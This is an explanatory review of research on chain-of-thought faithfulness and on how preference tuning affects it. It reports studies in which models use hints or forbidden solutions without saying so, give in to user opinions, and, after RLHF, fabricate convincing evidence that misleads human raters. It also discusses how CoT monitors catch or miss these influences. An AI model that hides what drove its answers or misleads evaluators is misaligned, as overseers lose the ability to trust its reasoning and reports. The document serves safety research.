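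Turpin and colleagues suggested that RLHF might encourage this, since it rewards explanations that people find convincing. Their experiment couldn't test that, because both models had already been fine-tuned as assistants.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a block of metadata containing the answer, and what looked like leaked grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Chen and colleagues also tracked this rate during outcome-based reinforcement learning, where it rose early, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

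The exact figures are uncertain. A Redwood Research replication, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, tested 30 models and could not reproduce the results for R1, which followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and acknowledged them far more often. Part of the gap may come from the model used as the judge. Claude 3 Opus gave a figure close to the original, while Claude Opus 4.8 found many more acknowledgements in the same transcripts, and there were no reliable labels to show which was right.

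Anthropic had said in its documentation for several newer models that this kind of test no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. The Redwood replication found that these models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models had some of the higher rates of following wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open about the hints it used. But OpenAI shows only a summary of these models' reasoning, and the summary may have left out some mentions of the hints.

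Acknowledgement also depends heavily on the cue. Chua and Evans found rates near zero for every model, including R1, when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?". Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. The same cue, identically worded, appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search. Every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor its answer when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for Olmo 3.1 32B.

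### Comparing base, tuned and reasoning models

The broadest comparison, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), tested 34 base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions and found no clear advantage for either. The researchers inserted a random word into each question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In one example, describing a building as "greyish" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation didn't mention the colour.

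Siegel and colleagues also counted how often explanations mentioned inserted words that had made no difference, because a model could otherwise get a perfect acknowledgement rate by repeating the whole question every time. Tuned models did better than base models on one set of commonsense questions but worse on a set about whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the difference seemed to come from length, since longer explanations mentioned more of both the words that mattered and those that didn't. Larger models were better at telling the two apart.

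This is weak evidence about preference tuning in particular, because the tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning and the base models were imitating explanations written by people. Siegel and colleagues also point out that on commonsense tasks like these, when a model answers correctly, a plausible explanation probably doesn't conflict with a faithful one.

Chua and Evans found a much larger difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time, while DeepSeek V3, a chat model built on the same base, did so 7% of the time. The rates for the other two reasoning models were 47% and 68%, and the highest rate for any chat model was 13%.

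Chua and Evans suspected that reward models were part of the reason. A reward model that scores a whole response may penalise one that wavers and then defers to a professor, whereas a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the reasoning. To test this, they collected pairs of responses with the same answer, where only one response acknowledged the cue, and had GPT-4o score them as a stand-in for a reward model. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response without the acknowledgement 63–71% of the time. This is suggestive, but GPT-4o was not the reward model for any of these systems, and scoring existing responses doesn't show what training would do. Ferreira and colleagues have since studied the effect of training in a controlled DPO experiment.

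R1 and V3 also differ in ways other than the reward. Reasoning models often write two to five times as much, which gives them more chances to mention a cue. Chua and Evans checked for this by penalising acknowledgements of cues that had not changed the answer, and the reasoning models still scored higher. Imitation can also produce much of the effect. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 70B on R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, the resulting model acknowledged the professor cue 48% of the time, while Meta's own tuned version almost never did.

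### Does rewarding correct answers help?

Papers from 2026 disagree about this, partly because they measure different things. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning. They scored the reasoning by how well another model could use it to detect the influence of a hint:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

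The true positive rate is the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores 0.

Averaged over both models, the score rose by up to 0.17 in the first 300 steps of training on instruction-following tasks, 0.11 on maths and 0.06 on science. Over the next 500 steps, the score fell 0.04 from its early peak with maths training and showed no further gain with science training. The early figures are the best scores in that period, so noise probably inflates them a little. The pattern still resembles the early rise and plateau that Chen and colleagues saw. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

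Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, report that reinforcement learning on visual questions raised accuracy but reduced faithfulness, by which they mean agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. A model that argued for Hohokam and then answered Hohokam would pass their test, however much the professor had influenced it. So their result doesn't directly contradict that of Xiong and colleagues.

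The behavior that the training data rewards may matter more than the training method. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so copying it usually earned a reward, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. The authors argue that standard reinforcement learning can reinforce such a shortcut without making it visible in the reasoning. Ordinary problems with no usable hint would not create this incentive.

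### One model at successive stages

Most of these comparisons involve models from different families as well as different training stages, and family differences alone can be large. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, although both are reasoning models.

A cleaner test gives the same questions and cue to checkpoints from one model's training. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) did this in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, using the Olmo 3 32B checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues released. They chose 100 difficult exam questions that every checkpoint could usually answer, added metadata containing a wrong answer, and sampled 20 responses to each question.

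| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Follows the cue | Unacknowledged, among answers that follow it | Effect of writing out reasoning on cue-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19% | 43% | −11 points |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | +2 points |
| After outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% | −13 points |

Dhoot and colleagues also tested the base model, but they draw no conclusions from it because it often answered without reasoning. The change in the unacknowledged share between the last two rows is not statistically significant.

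In the transcripts, the SFT model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata disagreed, and said that it would go with the metadata anyway. The DPO model more often made a new argument for the planted answer and presented it as its own. Writing out the reasoning helped the model resist the cue at the checkpoints before and after DPO, but made almost no difference at the DPO checkpoint itself. We would expect this pattern if preference tuning made reasoning more plausible without making it more faithful.

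The rates need some care, though, because DPO also made the model follow the cue less often. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how common each kind of answer was. Answers that followed the cue and acknowledged it fell from about 11% of all answers to 6%, while answers that followed it without acknowledging it barely changed, from about 8% to 9%. On this estimate, DPO mostly removed the cases that a reader could have spotted.

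The results also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Among the responses that Dhoot and colleagues count as unacknowledged, 48% after SFT, 57% after DPO and 76% after outcome-based training still mentioned some part of the metadata, such as a field giving the question's success rate, without crediting the planted answer. The share of all cue-following answers that never mentioned the metadata was therefore roughly 22%, 25% and 12%, respectively. If any mention of the metadata counts as acknowledgement, DPO makes little difference and outcome-based training appears to help.

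The results also might not carry over to tuning on human preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes the data for the 7B version of this reasoning model. Its DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs ranked by model size, not by people. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If the 32B version's data was similar, its SFT checkpoint may have inherited R1's tendency to discuss cues, as the distilled Llama model seems to have done.

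Other measurements on Olmo 3 give a more favourable picture of post-training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps another model predict what the first will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient's age led it to diagnose heart disease, for instance, a predictor should expect the diagnosis to depend on age. They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

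$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. The two accuracies are the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and without it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%.

Across 18 finished models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In Olmo 3, it generally rose during post-training, at both sizes and in both the reasoning and ordinary chat versions, although one round of supervised tuning for the chat version lowered it. The rise is compatible with Dhoot and colleagues' result, because a model can get better at describing how it usually makes medical predictions and still not mention a planted answer in an exam.

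*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the reasoning is useful to a reader, although the readers were models. Dalton took written working for multi-digit addition from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and gave it to other checkpoints. These checkpoints answered correctly more often when the working came from the outcome-trained checkpoint than when it came from the SFT or DPO checkpoints. DPO made the model about as sensitive to statements about carried digits as outcome-based training did, but without a comparable gain in accuracy.

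### Is an unmentioned cue really unfaithful?

Some researchers think the cue test sets the wrong standard. An early version of this objection appeared in the 2024 post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, and Zaman and Srivastava make it more precise in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many parts of a network and any short account in words must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the cue test were faithful by other measures.

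METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that overseers need reasoning informative enough to reveal what a model is doing, even if the model never says that it used a clue. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model calculates 16 and then 23 in its reasoning without saying why, a reader can see that something is odd.

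METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, with clues of varying difficulty. Some clues were so complicated that the models could use them only by writing out the steps. In 21,272 responses involving such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A detector built on OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem and the response but not the clue, caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of genuine solutions. It still caught about 99% of clue use when the clues were trivial and the reasoning often didn't mention them.

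Dhoot and colleagues found something similar in 11 models from six families. Every model followed simple hints more often than chance, often without saying so. When the hint required a calculation, the rate at which most models followed it without saying so fell close to chance. This is encouraging for monitoring models for elaborate plans, but less so for detecting when a user's stated opinion has swayed the answer, because a model can follow an opinion without calculating anything.

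One reply to Zaman and Srivastava is that the cue matters more than other missing details because it decided the answer. Jia and colleagues argue that complete reasoning should contain all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer, so that someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Reasoning that barely changes when a hint reverses the answer clearly fails this standard. Summaries have to omit things, but an explanation that replaces the deciding factor with a different one will mislead its reader.

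Gema and colleagues provide evidence that these omissions make biased answers harder to detect. They asked two monitor models to detect when an answer had followed a user's preference. The monitors did worse where more answers followed the preference without recording the decision to do so, with correlations of −0.54 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.78 for GPT-4o-mini. Reading the chain of thought detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference appeared in the user's message, not when it came from a tool.

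METR's much better detection rate may reflect its choice of task. A model that can't solve a hard maths problem will struggle to write a convincing derivation of the answer, so its reasoning has visible gaps when it uses a clue. A model can much more easily write a plausible argument for either side of a political or ethical question, so the reader may not notice the cue's influence unless the model names it.

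## The Math Book experiment: a reward model that sees only the explanation

Chua and Evans suspected that reward models discourage models from admitting that a cue influenced their answers, but they only had GPT-4o score existing responses. Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the judgements of real reward models. They gave a model a cue that would improve its answers and told it not to use the cue. The reward model could read the response but could not check whether the model had obeyed. In most comparisons, training made the model rely more on the forbidden cue without a matching increase in how often it admitted doing so. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference tuning can make explanations less faithful. However, the set-up gave the model an unusually strong incentive not to mention the cue, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

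### Two forbidden cues

In the Math Book setting, the model answers multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt contains a "math book" with three problems, including the one the model has to solve. The book has solutions to that problem and one other, and the prompt includes an instruction not to use the solutions.

In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing good things about "his" or "her" service. The toolmaker's job is the forbidden cue, because the prompt tells the model not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. These questions have no right answer, so the researchers count how often the model picks the stereotypical pronoun.

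Ferreira and colleagues ask each question again with a counterfactual prompt, which is identical except that the cue is missing. In Math Book, they swap the real solution for the solution to an unrelated problem. In BiasQA, they replace the job with a neutral word such as "person". The difference between the two results measures how much the model relies on the cue.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each explanation acknowledged the cue. On samples of 100 responses, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 95% of the time in Math Book but only 79% of the time in BiasQA, where it tended to count explanations as acknowledging the cue when they didn't. The BiasQA acknowledgement rates are therefore probably too high.

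The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the researchers repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B. The 8B model already broke the Math Book rule before any further training. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, it got 74.8% of the problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned using the solutions.

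### Why silence scores best

Ferreira and colleagues used two publicly available Skywork reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first had the larger one score three kinds of response to 200 Math Book problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solutions, and a right answer that didn't mention them. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones, and highest when they didn't mention the solutions. When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the solutions from the prompt, right answers scored highly with or without the admission. The reward model apparently penalised breaking the rule rather than openness in general.

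A human judge might well score the responses the same way, because a copied solution can look just like a genuine one. Copying also works on problems the model can't solve, so training to maximise this reward should encourage copying.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training anything. The language model writes *N* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. The language model doesn't change, so any difference in the results comes from the reward model's choices. The table shows the results when the 27-billion-parameter reward model chose from 16 responses by the 8B model.

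| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: right answers without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledges using the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers with the job | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers without the job | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledges using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

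The Math Book result is weaker than it first looks. Selection raised accuracy by 18 points with the solution in the prompt and by 22 points without it, because the reward model is good at recognising right answers wherever they come from. The accuracy advantage from having the solution in the prompt therefore fell from 18.8 points to 15.0. The drop in acknowledgement amounts to two or three questions out of 254.

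BiasQA gives much better evidence. Selection barely changed the answers when the job was missing, but made them far more stereotypical when the job was present. The gap between the two conditions grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful explanations. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the response gives the answer that the cue favours without acknowledging the cue, and the model gives a different answer to the counterfactual prompt. The count rose steadily with *N* in both settings. It is hard to interpret in Math Book, though, because it compares the best of *N* responses with one random response to the counterfactual prompt. It would rise even if the reward model only picked out correct answers and had no effect on copying.

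### Training with DPO

For the DPO experiment, the model wrote ten responses to each training prompt. The response the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer. The researchers then tested the trained model in two ways, with greedy decoding and by taking the most common answer among 16 samples. They did this for two settings and two reward models, which made eight comparisons.

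In seven of the eight comparisons, the model relied more on the cue after DPO, while its rate of acknowledging the cue rose by less or fell. The exception was BiasQA with the smaller reward model and majority voting. The 3B model also showed this pattern in seven of eight comparisons.

The DPO results on Math Book are better evidence than the best-of-N results, because DPO hardly changed the model's ability to solve problems unaided. With the larger reward model and greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.6% when the prompt contained the solution, but only from 56.7% to 57.7% when it didn't. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from better use of the forbidden solution. The model almost never acknowledged using the solutions before DPO, and the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.3% afterward, so DPO mainly increased the amount of unacknowledged copying rather than making the model less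 open about it.

The share of unfaithful explanations, by the definition above, also rose in six of the eight comparisons for the 8B model:

| Unfaithful explanations | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| DPO with the 8B reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO with the 27B reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

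The effect depends on the reward model. In BiasQA, the larger one considerably increased the share of unfaithful explanations, while the smaller one slightly reduced it. The increases in Math Book under greedy decoding are small, at roughly two and six questions out of 254.

### Telling the reward model what determined the answer

The proposed fix gives the reward model the information it lacks. The researchers compare the answer in each response with the answer in one of the model's responses to the counterfactual prompt. If the answers differ, they attribute the original answer to the cue (a "causal attribution") and add an admission to the text that the reward model reads, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model already penalises such admissions, so it needs no retraining.

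They tried two rules for adding the confession. The looser rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The stricter rule adds it only when the original answer matches the cue and the counterfactual one doesn't, which requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

In best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the stricter rule closed 41% of the gap between results with and without the cue in Math Book, and 71% in BiasQA. The looser rule closed 9% and 32%. Adding the confession to every response had little effect, so the benefit depends on attaching it to the right responses.

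The repair also helped after DPO. With the larger reward model and the stricter rule, the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA fell from 20.8% to 12.3% under greedy decoding and from 25.0% to 11.7% under majority voting. The reductions in Math Book were much smaller, from 27.2% to 23.6% and from 33.9% to 32.5%. Across both rules and both reward models, the repaired version had fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons.

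The results in Math Book may be weaker partly because a single counterfactual response is a noisy test. If the model can solve a problem unaided half the time, a genuine solution will get a false confession about half the time. The looser rule also adds a confession when the model gives two different wrong answers, so it is less specific to copying.

The repair made the explanations more reliable largely because the model used the cue less, which left less to omit. It did little to make the model acknowledge the cue more often. In best-of-16 selection, the stricter rule cut stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, but acknowledgement stayed at about 30%. In Math Book, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.5% and acknowledgement stayed below 2%. After DPO, acknowledgement rose in several BiasQA cases but remained around 5% or lower in Math Book.

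A developer also has to know which cue to remove, which is easy when the experiment planted it but much harder when the influence is subtle or unexpected. As a preliminary test of transfer, Ferreira and colleagues gave 300 software questions in the same format to the models trained on Math Book. The stricter rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, by about two percentage points each time. Using a lie detector to inform preference labels carries its own risk. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a detector that reads the model's internals can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

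### How far the result applies to ordinary preference tuning

The starting model, which Ferreira and colleagues call "base", is an instruction-tuned model that Meta had already post-trained. The experiment therefore shows what an additional round of preference tuning does, but not what the first round does. The 18-point gap in Math Book before DPO could come from earlier preference tuning, from supervised tuning, or from neither.

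The conflict between the reward and the instruction is a more serious limitation. The reward model penalised admissions only when the prompt forbade using the solutions, and most requests to a chat model contain no such rule. A DPO run without the instruction would have helped show how much of the effect depends on it, but the researchers compared only the reward scores with and without the instruction.

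Conflicts like this probably occur in practice, since developers want models to avoid stereotypes and to give answers that people like. In Chua and Evans's test, GPT-4o usually preferred the response that didn't acknowledge the cue, although nothing had forbidden the model to use it. So a penalty for admissions may not require an explicit rule. It is unclear how common such penalties are in real preference data.

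The models were also small. The effect in Math Book was larger for the 3B model, whose share of unfaithful explanations rose from 21.1% to 39.9% under majority voting, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also often use simple hints without mentioning them. It suggests RLHF as a plausible cause, but it tests only finished models.

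Finally, the experiment measures faithfulness, not legibility, since a model could copy an answer and still write algebra that a reader can check. Ferreira and colleagues did not test whether readers became worse at spotting wrong answers. BiasQA has no wrong answers to spot, so the main harm is that a reader may mistake a biased answer for an unbiased one.

### Using DPO to prefer faithful explanations

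Developers can also use DPO to favour faithful explanations. Several groups have scored a model's explanations for faithfulness and used the scores to choose the preferred explanation in each pair.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then write five explanations for each answer. They estimated how much each word in the question contributed to the answer, and how much it contributed to each explanation. Their measure of agreement is the Spearman rank correlation:

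$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of words, and *d_i* is the difference between word *i*'s rank in importance for the answer and its rank for the explanation. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Each DPO pair used the highest-scoring explanation as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

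On a set of commonsense questions, DPO raised the 8B model's average score from 0.182 to 0.206, which is still low agreement. Supervised tuning on the same preferred explanations, without the rejected ones, lowered the score to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast between good and bad explanations is essential.

DPO also barely changed how plausible people found the explanations. Three annotators rated 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 before DPO and 2.88 after. Nearly all the explanations were already plausible, so these ratings would not have shown which ones were more faithful. The faithfulness scores would not help a reader find mistakes either, because they were about the same for right and wrong answers.

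Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. Like DPO, their training method raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would have answered without a cue in the prompt. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a good example.

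This worked well for cues like those in the training data. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-influenced answers that the monitor caught from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut, and suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and then did so.

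The model in that example is still sycophantic, but the reader can now see it. Hase and Potts reward the model for disclosing a cue's influence and don't penalise the influence itself. The repair in the Math Book experiment penalised use of the cue and changed disclosure much less. A developer who wants the model both to rely less on cues and to disclose their influence would probably need to reward both.

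### Whether the gains carry over to other measures

If these methods made explanations more faithful in general, improving one measure should improve the others. Admoni and colleagues found that gains carried over to new sets of questions but largely not to other ways of estimating a word's importance. They compared LIME, which hides random words and observes the effect, with a method based on the model's gradients. The two methods picked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. So either at least one of them is a poor guide to which explanation is most faithful, or they measure quite different things.

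Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, made a broader comparison. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to do better on one faithfulness measure, using either DPO or supervised tuning, and then tested them on others. Four of the measures involve altering the written reasoning:

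- Cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake or replacing it with filler should change the answer if the model relies on the reasoning.
- Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer the same.

Another measure removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure improved the measures based on the prompt and written reasoning in 47 of 55 cases. But training on one of the four text-altering measures improved another of the four in only 96 of 144 cases, when random changes would have done so in about half. Training models to respond to added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the models became sensitive to any change in the text.

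The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with supervised tuning, on measures with a maximum score of 1. Sun and colleagues left out the cue test because its results depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. So we can't tell from their results whether a model trained on these measures would be more likely to mention a professor's opinion or a solution in a math book.

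A model can become more consistent with its own reasoning without relying on it more. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model fills in a checklist that fully determines its verdict. They edited the checklist and tested whether the verdict changed to match. In the DPO preference pairs, the preferred response followed the edited checklist and the rejected one kept the original verdict.

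On a chemistry grading task, the share of cases where Qwen3 8B's answers matched the checklist both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On a fact-checking task, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its verdicts matched its unedited checklists 93% of the time, up from 72%. But the share that matched both before and after the edit fell from 31% to 29%. Someone reading only the unedited outputs would see better answers with more consistent reasoning, and could easily conclude that the checklist now determined the verdict.

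Even in Hase and Potts's work, the large gains were limited to certain kinds of cue. They scored monitoring by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared. For cues that favoured an answer, training raised Qwen3 235B's score from 34% to 72%. For cues that counted against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, a similar training run raised it only from 53% to 57%. Training on planted cues also didn't help a second model predict the trained model's answers to more general variations of a question. Developers may therefore need to train on many kinds of influence, and a model could still fail to mention one that was missing from its training.

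## Wrong answers that human raters accept: the QuALITY and programming study and its failed replication

Most of the faithfulness measures above use language models as judges, so they can't show whether people have become better or worse at spotting mistakes. Testing this requires people to judge a model's answers to questions with known solutions, before and after preference tuning. The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Raters approved more answers after the model was tuned, although hardly any more were right, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones.

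Another team later found that the reward models for one of the two tasks had scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The raters did make the mistakes, but the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward records whether a rater with limited time thinks the answer is correct. RLHF optimises the training reward, an automatic stand-in for the raters' judgment.

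The training reward probably reproduces the raters' weaknesses, such as a preference for confident rhetoric. But text can score well on a reward model without persuading people. For example, a summarising model trained to maximise word overlap with reference summaries learned to write text that people could easily see was barely readable. The experiment therefore tested whether a model that learned its habits from an automatic reward could also persuade people who had no part in the training.

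Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They contrast it with earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately trained or prompted a model to mislead.

### The tasks, the models and the raters

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept two of the four options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

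The starting model for reading was Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, it was DeepSeek-Coder 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 2,148 solutions. The researchers then trained both with PPO. Because the "before" models had already had supervised fine-tuning, the comparison isolates the reinforcement learning stage, which few human studies do.

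They used three training rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers with arguments, which came from an earlier study of debate.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers.
- **Programming:** a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

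There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers built a reward that imitated how raters had checked programs in a pilot, using an average of 2.4 simple tests each. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Full correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so even before the main experiment, human approval of code was more closely tied to passing a couple of simple tests than to whether the code worked.

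The reading raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question with access to the passage. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the raters could search it but not read it all. The programming raters were ten students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

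Each group judged both models' answers to 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters gave their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers had dropped 10 of the original 45 reading raters for low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average.

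### Approval rose and accuracy fell

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | about 11 | about 8 | about 14 |
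| Extra right answers accepted, per 100 answers | about −5 | about 1 | about 0 |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behavior, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

The last two rows are estimates from the published figures. Approval (*A*) counts right answers accepted (*R*) plus wrong answers accepted (*W*). The error rate (*E*) counts wrong answers accepted plus right answers rejected. If the number of right answers stays the same, then

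$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta R = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

where Δ means the change after tuning. In programming, and in reading with the general reward, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, raters also accepted fewer right answers, and their final error rate of 58.5% was worse than they would have managed by tossing a coin. If tuning had made the arguments more legible, raters should have rejected more of the wrong answers and accepted at least as many of the right ones.

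Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, which largely rules out the possibility that the rate rose only because fine-tuning corrected the obvious mistakes. Each question in the reading task has only two options, so two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same one, and only their arguments differ. The control is looser for programming, because two failed programs can have different bugs.

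Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew the problems were hard and most programs probably had bugs.

### How the wrong answers changed

The researchers used raters' explanations of their verdicts to work out why the tuned models' errors were harder to catch. On the reading task, both models made up evidence, but the tuned model did so more convincingly. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the starting model argued loosely that publishers would have more money to invest. The tuned model defended the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from economic research, including figures in billions of dollars. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics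 indicate that the answer is correct".

When the tuned model quoted real passages, it also chose better ones, and its arguments were more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject the answer. The tuned model's causal mistakes were also more subtle.

Some of this is ordinary improvement in writing. A model fine-tuned on only 531 examples is often incoherent, and almost any training that made it write coherently would have removed a clue that raters used to spot errors. The raters still lost that clue without gaining another.

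Preference tuning is probably not the main source of made-up references in general. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested successive checkpoints of three open models on 900 questions. The odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base models' odds after supervised tuning and 17 times after DPO, so most of the rise came before preference tuning. The DPO models also gave at least 50% more citations per answer than the supervised ones, which gave them more chances to include a false one. The early rise fits Wen and colleagues' observation that their starting model already fabricated evidence, though less convincingly.

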